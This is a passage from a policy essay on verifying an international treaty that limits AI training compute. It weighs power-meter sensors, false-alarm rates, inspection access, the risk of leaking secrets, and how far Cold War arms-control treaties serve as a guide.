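Delaying the data is risky. Hosts often like delay because old information is less useful to a rival. But if the host in this example used the entire site for a secret run, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three days and 10²⁶ in about 33. A monthly report would come too late for a 10²⁵ limit and barely in time for a 10²⁶ one. Inspectors need the alarm within hours, even if the raw readings never leave the site.

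### Testing it together

Open Skies certification tested only what a camera could record. For an AI sensor, the parties would also have to test leakage, using the same recordings they use to test detection.

Daley proposes a standard for the leakage test and calls it filterability. Under this standard, the body that runs the system should state what each instrument can reveal beyond compliance, test what repeated readings give away when an analyst combines them with other sources, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and let the host audit how inspectors handled it. Daley admits that nobody knows whether monitoring of AI computing can meet this standard against a hostile state.

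The same essay suggests agreeing beforehand on what kind of cheating the tests should assume, disclosing who pays for the tests, having independent teams repeat them, and publishing the margins of error. A jointly trusted panel would handle tests too sensitive to publish. These rules would make it harder for an opponent of the treaty to invent a new way of cheating each time a deal is close and cite it as proof that verification is impossible.

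Amodo is building a trial system that taps the network cables of a rack of H200 chips and re-runs the declared work. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

### The sharper look

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, concludes that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, which would visit sites when continuous monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports and cloud computing patterns showed an anomaly. The paper bases this on a study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors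 in 47% of cases, about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. Institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states inspecting each other did.

The proposal's most original idea is to have an anomaly in the computing data automatically trigger a challenge inspection. No government would then have to make an accusation, which matters because states rarely demand these inspections of a country with a powerful ally.

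The false alarm rate matters far more if alarms automatically trigger inspections. If 100 monitored sites each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, inspectors would visit an honest company about every ten days. Graduated responses would make false alarms less disruptive. The host might first hand over one day of stored readings, then let a mutually secured computer re-run a few jobs, and only then admit inspectors. The first step should burden an honest host no more than opening a canister lid did under the INF Treaty.

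### How much access to demand now

People disagree about how intrusive monitoring should be largely because they disagree about how small a violation it must detect. Enforcing MIRI's proposed ban at 10²⁴ operations would require measurements accurate to within 0.09% at a single large site. No sensor comes near that accuracy, so MIRI calls for heavy physical access. Under its draft, inspectors would at first have continuing access to the chips, and any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s do about 1.8 × 10²³ operations a year at 35% use, so six unmonitored clusters of that size could together reach the ban's threshold within a year.

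The strongest point in MIRI's favour is that verification can start before the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often substitute for tools that don't exist yet, and MIRI's *Summary* of their work says that visits to count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras could begin almost immediately. The drawback is the risk to secrets, because inspectors would also have to confirm that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, which they could hardly do without learning those methods. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan, and accept that risk because they consider a race to superintelligence worse. A government that doesn't share that fear has little reason to accept it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing today.

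Baker and colleagues aim to detect a larger violation, the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Five thousand chips running for three months at 35% use do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. They choose this scope partly because checking smaller users would intrude on ordinary computing, and they think a practical treaty might start with an even higher threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Only the last three could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect a host could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

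Whistleblowers and interviews are another way for the inspector to make up for a coarse sensor. An engineer can report a secret run without disclosing the model. This works better when the host needs more people for the violation and they are less loyal, so it suits large runs better than small ones.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group led from Oxford, gives the most optimistic timetable. It rates rules on data center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious work. That would require purpose-built devices in the data centers and a separate data center, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence confidentially. The estimate is more persuasive because it assumes that developers can split training across distant sites with little loss and that training methods improve quickly. But if training methods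 became three times more efficient each year, training would need about 240 times less compute after five years, so a treaty could not build today's threshold into the devices. Monitoring that checks each job directly would handle this change much better than monitoring that adds up a total. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also holds that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more reserved, noting that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

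Daley objects that better technology may not solve the problem. A host that fears spying restricts the data. The inspector is then less certain, and domestic opponents use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which renews the fear of spying. Improved analysis can speed up this cycle, because a program that finds a secret training run in power data can also find a company's schedule there. Daley also doubts that a country would accept monitoring if it expected a small lead in AI to become permanent, since the warning that monitoring provides would mainly help its rival.

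For a treaty signed soon, a threshold near 10²⁶ is about the lowest that any published sensor method could support, and only for a short time. Chip inventories, a slow meter on each site's power supply and a limited right to visit would fit such a treaty. Lower thresholds need either MIRI's level of access or several years of engineering.

### Where the older treaties are a poor guide

AI software lacks the stability that earlier treaties relied on. The INF negotiators could choose a single feature to check because the length of the SS-20's second stage was not going to change. Open Skies could keep its 30-centimetre limit for decades because the limit still did roughly what its negotiators intended. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Developers may change how they train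 models, which could remove the one-second pulse that a power meter is meant to detect. Some gains in ability now come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which needs no new training run.

The parties could write a schedule into the treaty that cuts the threshold to a third each year unless they agree otherwise, with a review whenever a new training method appears. A commission that needs everyone's agreement to change a limit, like the one for Open Skies, would be a mistake. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks an AI equivalent would need short, repeated test cycles, perhaps beginning as unofficial exercises.

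A leak would harm the host of an AI inspection much more than the host of a missile inspection. A rival that obtained the design of the SS-25's motor from an X-ray image would still have needed a factory to build the missile, but someone who copies a model's weights has the model. Copying also means that inspectors need to detect violations sooner. Washington could notice the Krasnoyarsk radar late and still complain in time, but Daley points out that detecting a secret training run after the host has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The remedy is weaker too. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed under the INF Treaty, and a destroyed missile left no copies. Engineers are working on ways to prove that a particular computer's memory is empty, but such a proof would not rule out a copy on a drive in another building.

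Sharing power readings from data centers with every member, as the Open Skies Treaty does with its aerial images, would expose any sensitive information the readings reveal to dozens of governments and, through them, perhaps to competing companies. An AI treaty should share its compliance verdicts widely but restrict the readings to very few people.

Inspectors can also leak information, because a cap on a sensor's output doesn't limit what they remember. Few companies wanted to hire inspectors for their experience monitoring the gate at Votkinsk, but an AI inspector who had spent two years inside the data centers of several rival companies would be worth a great deal to any of them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that international inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn.
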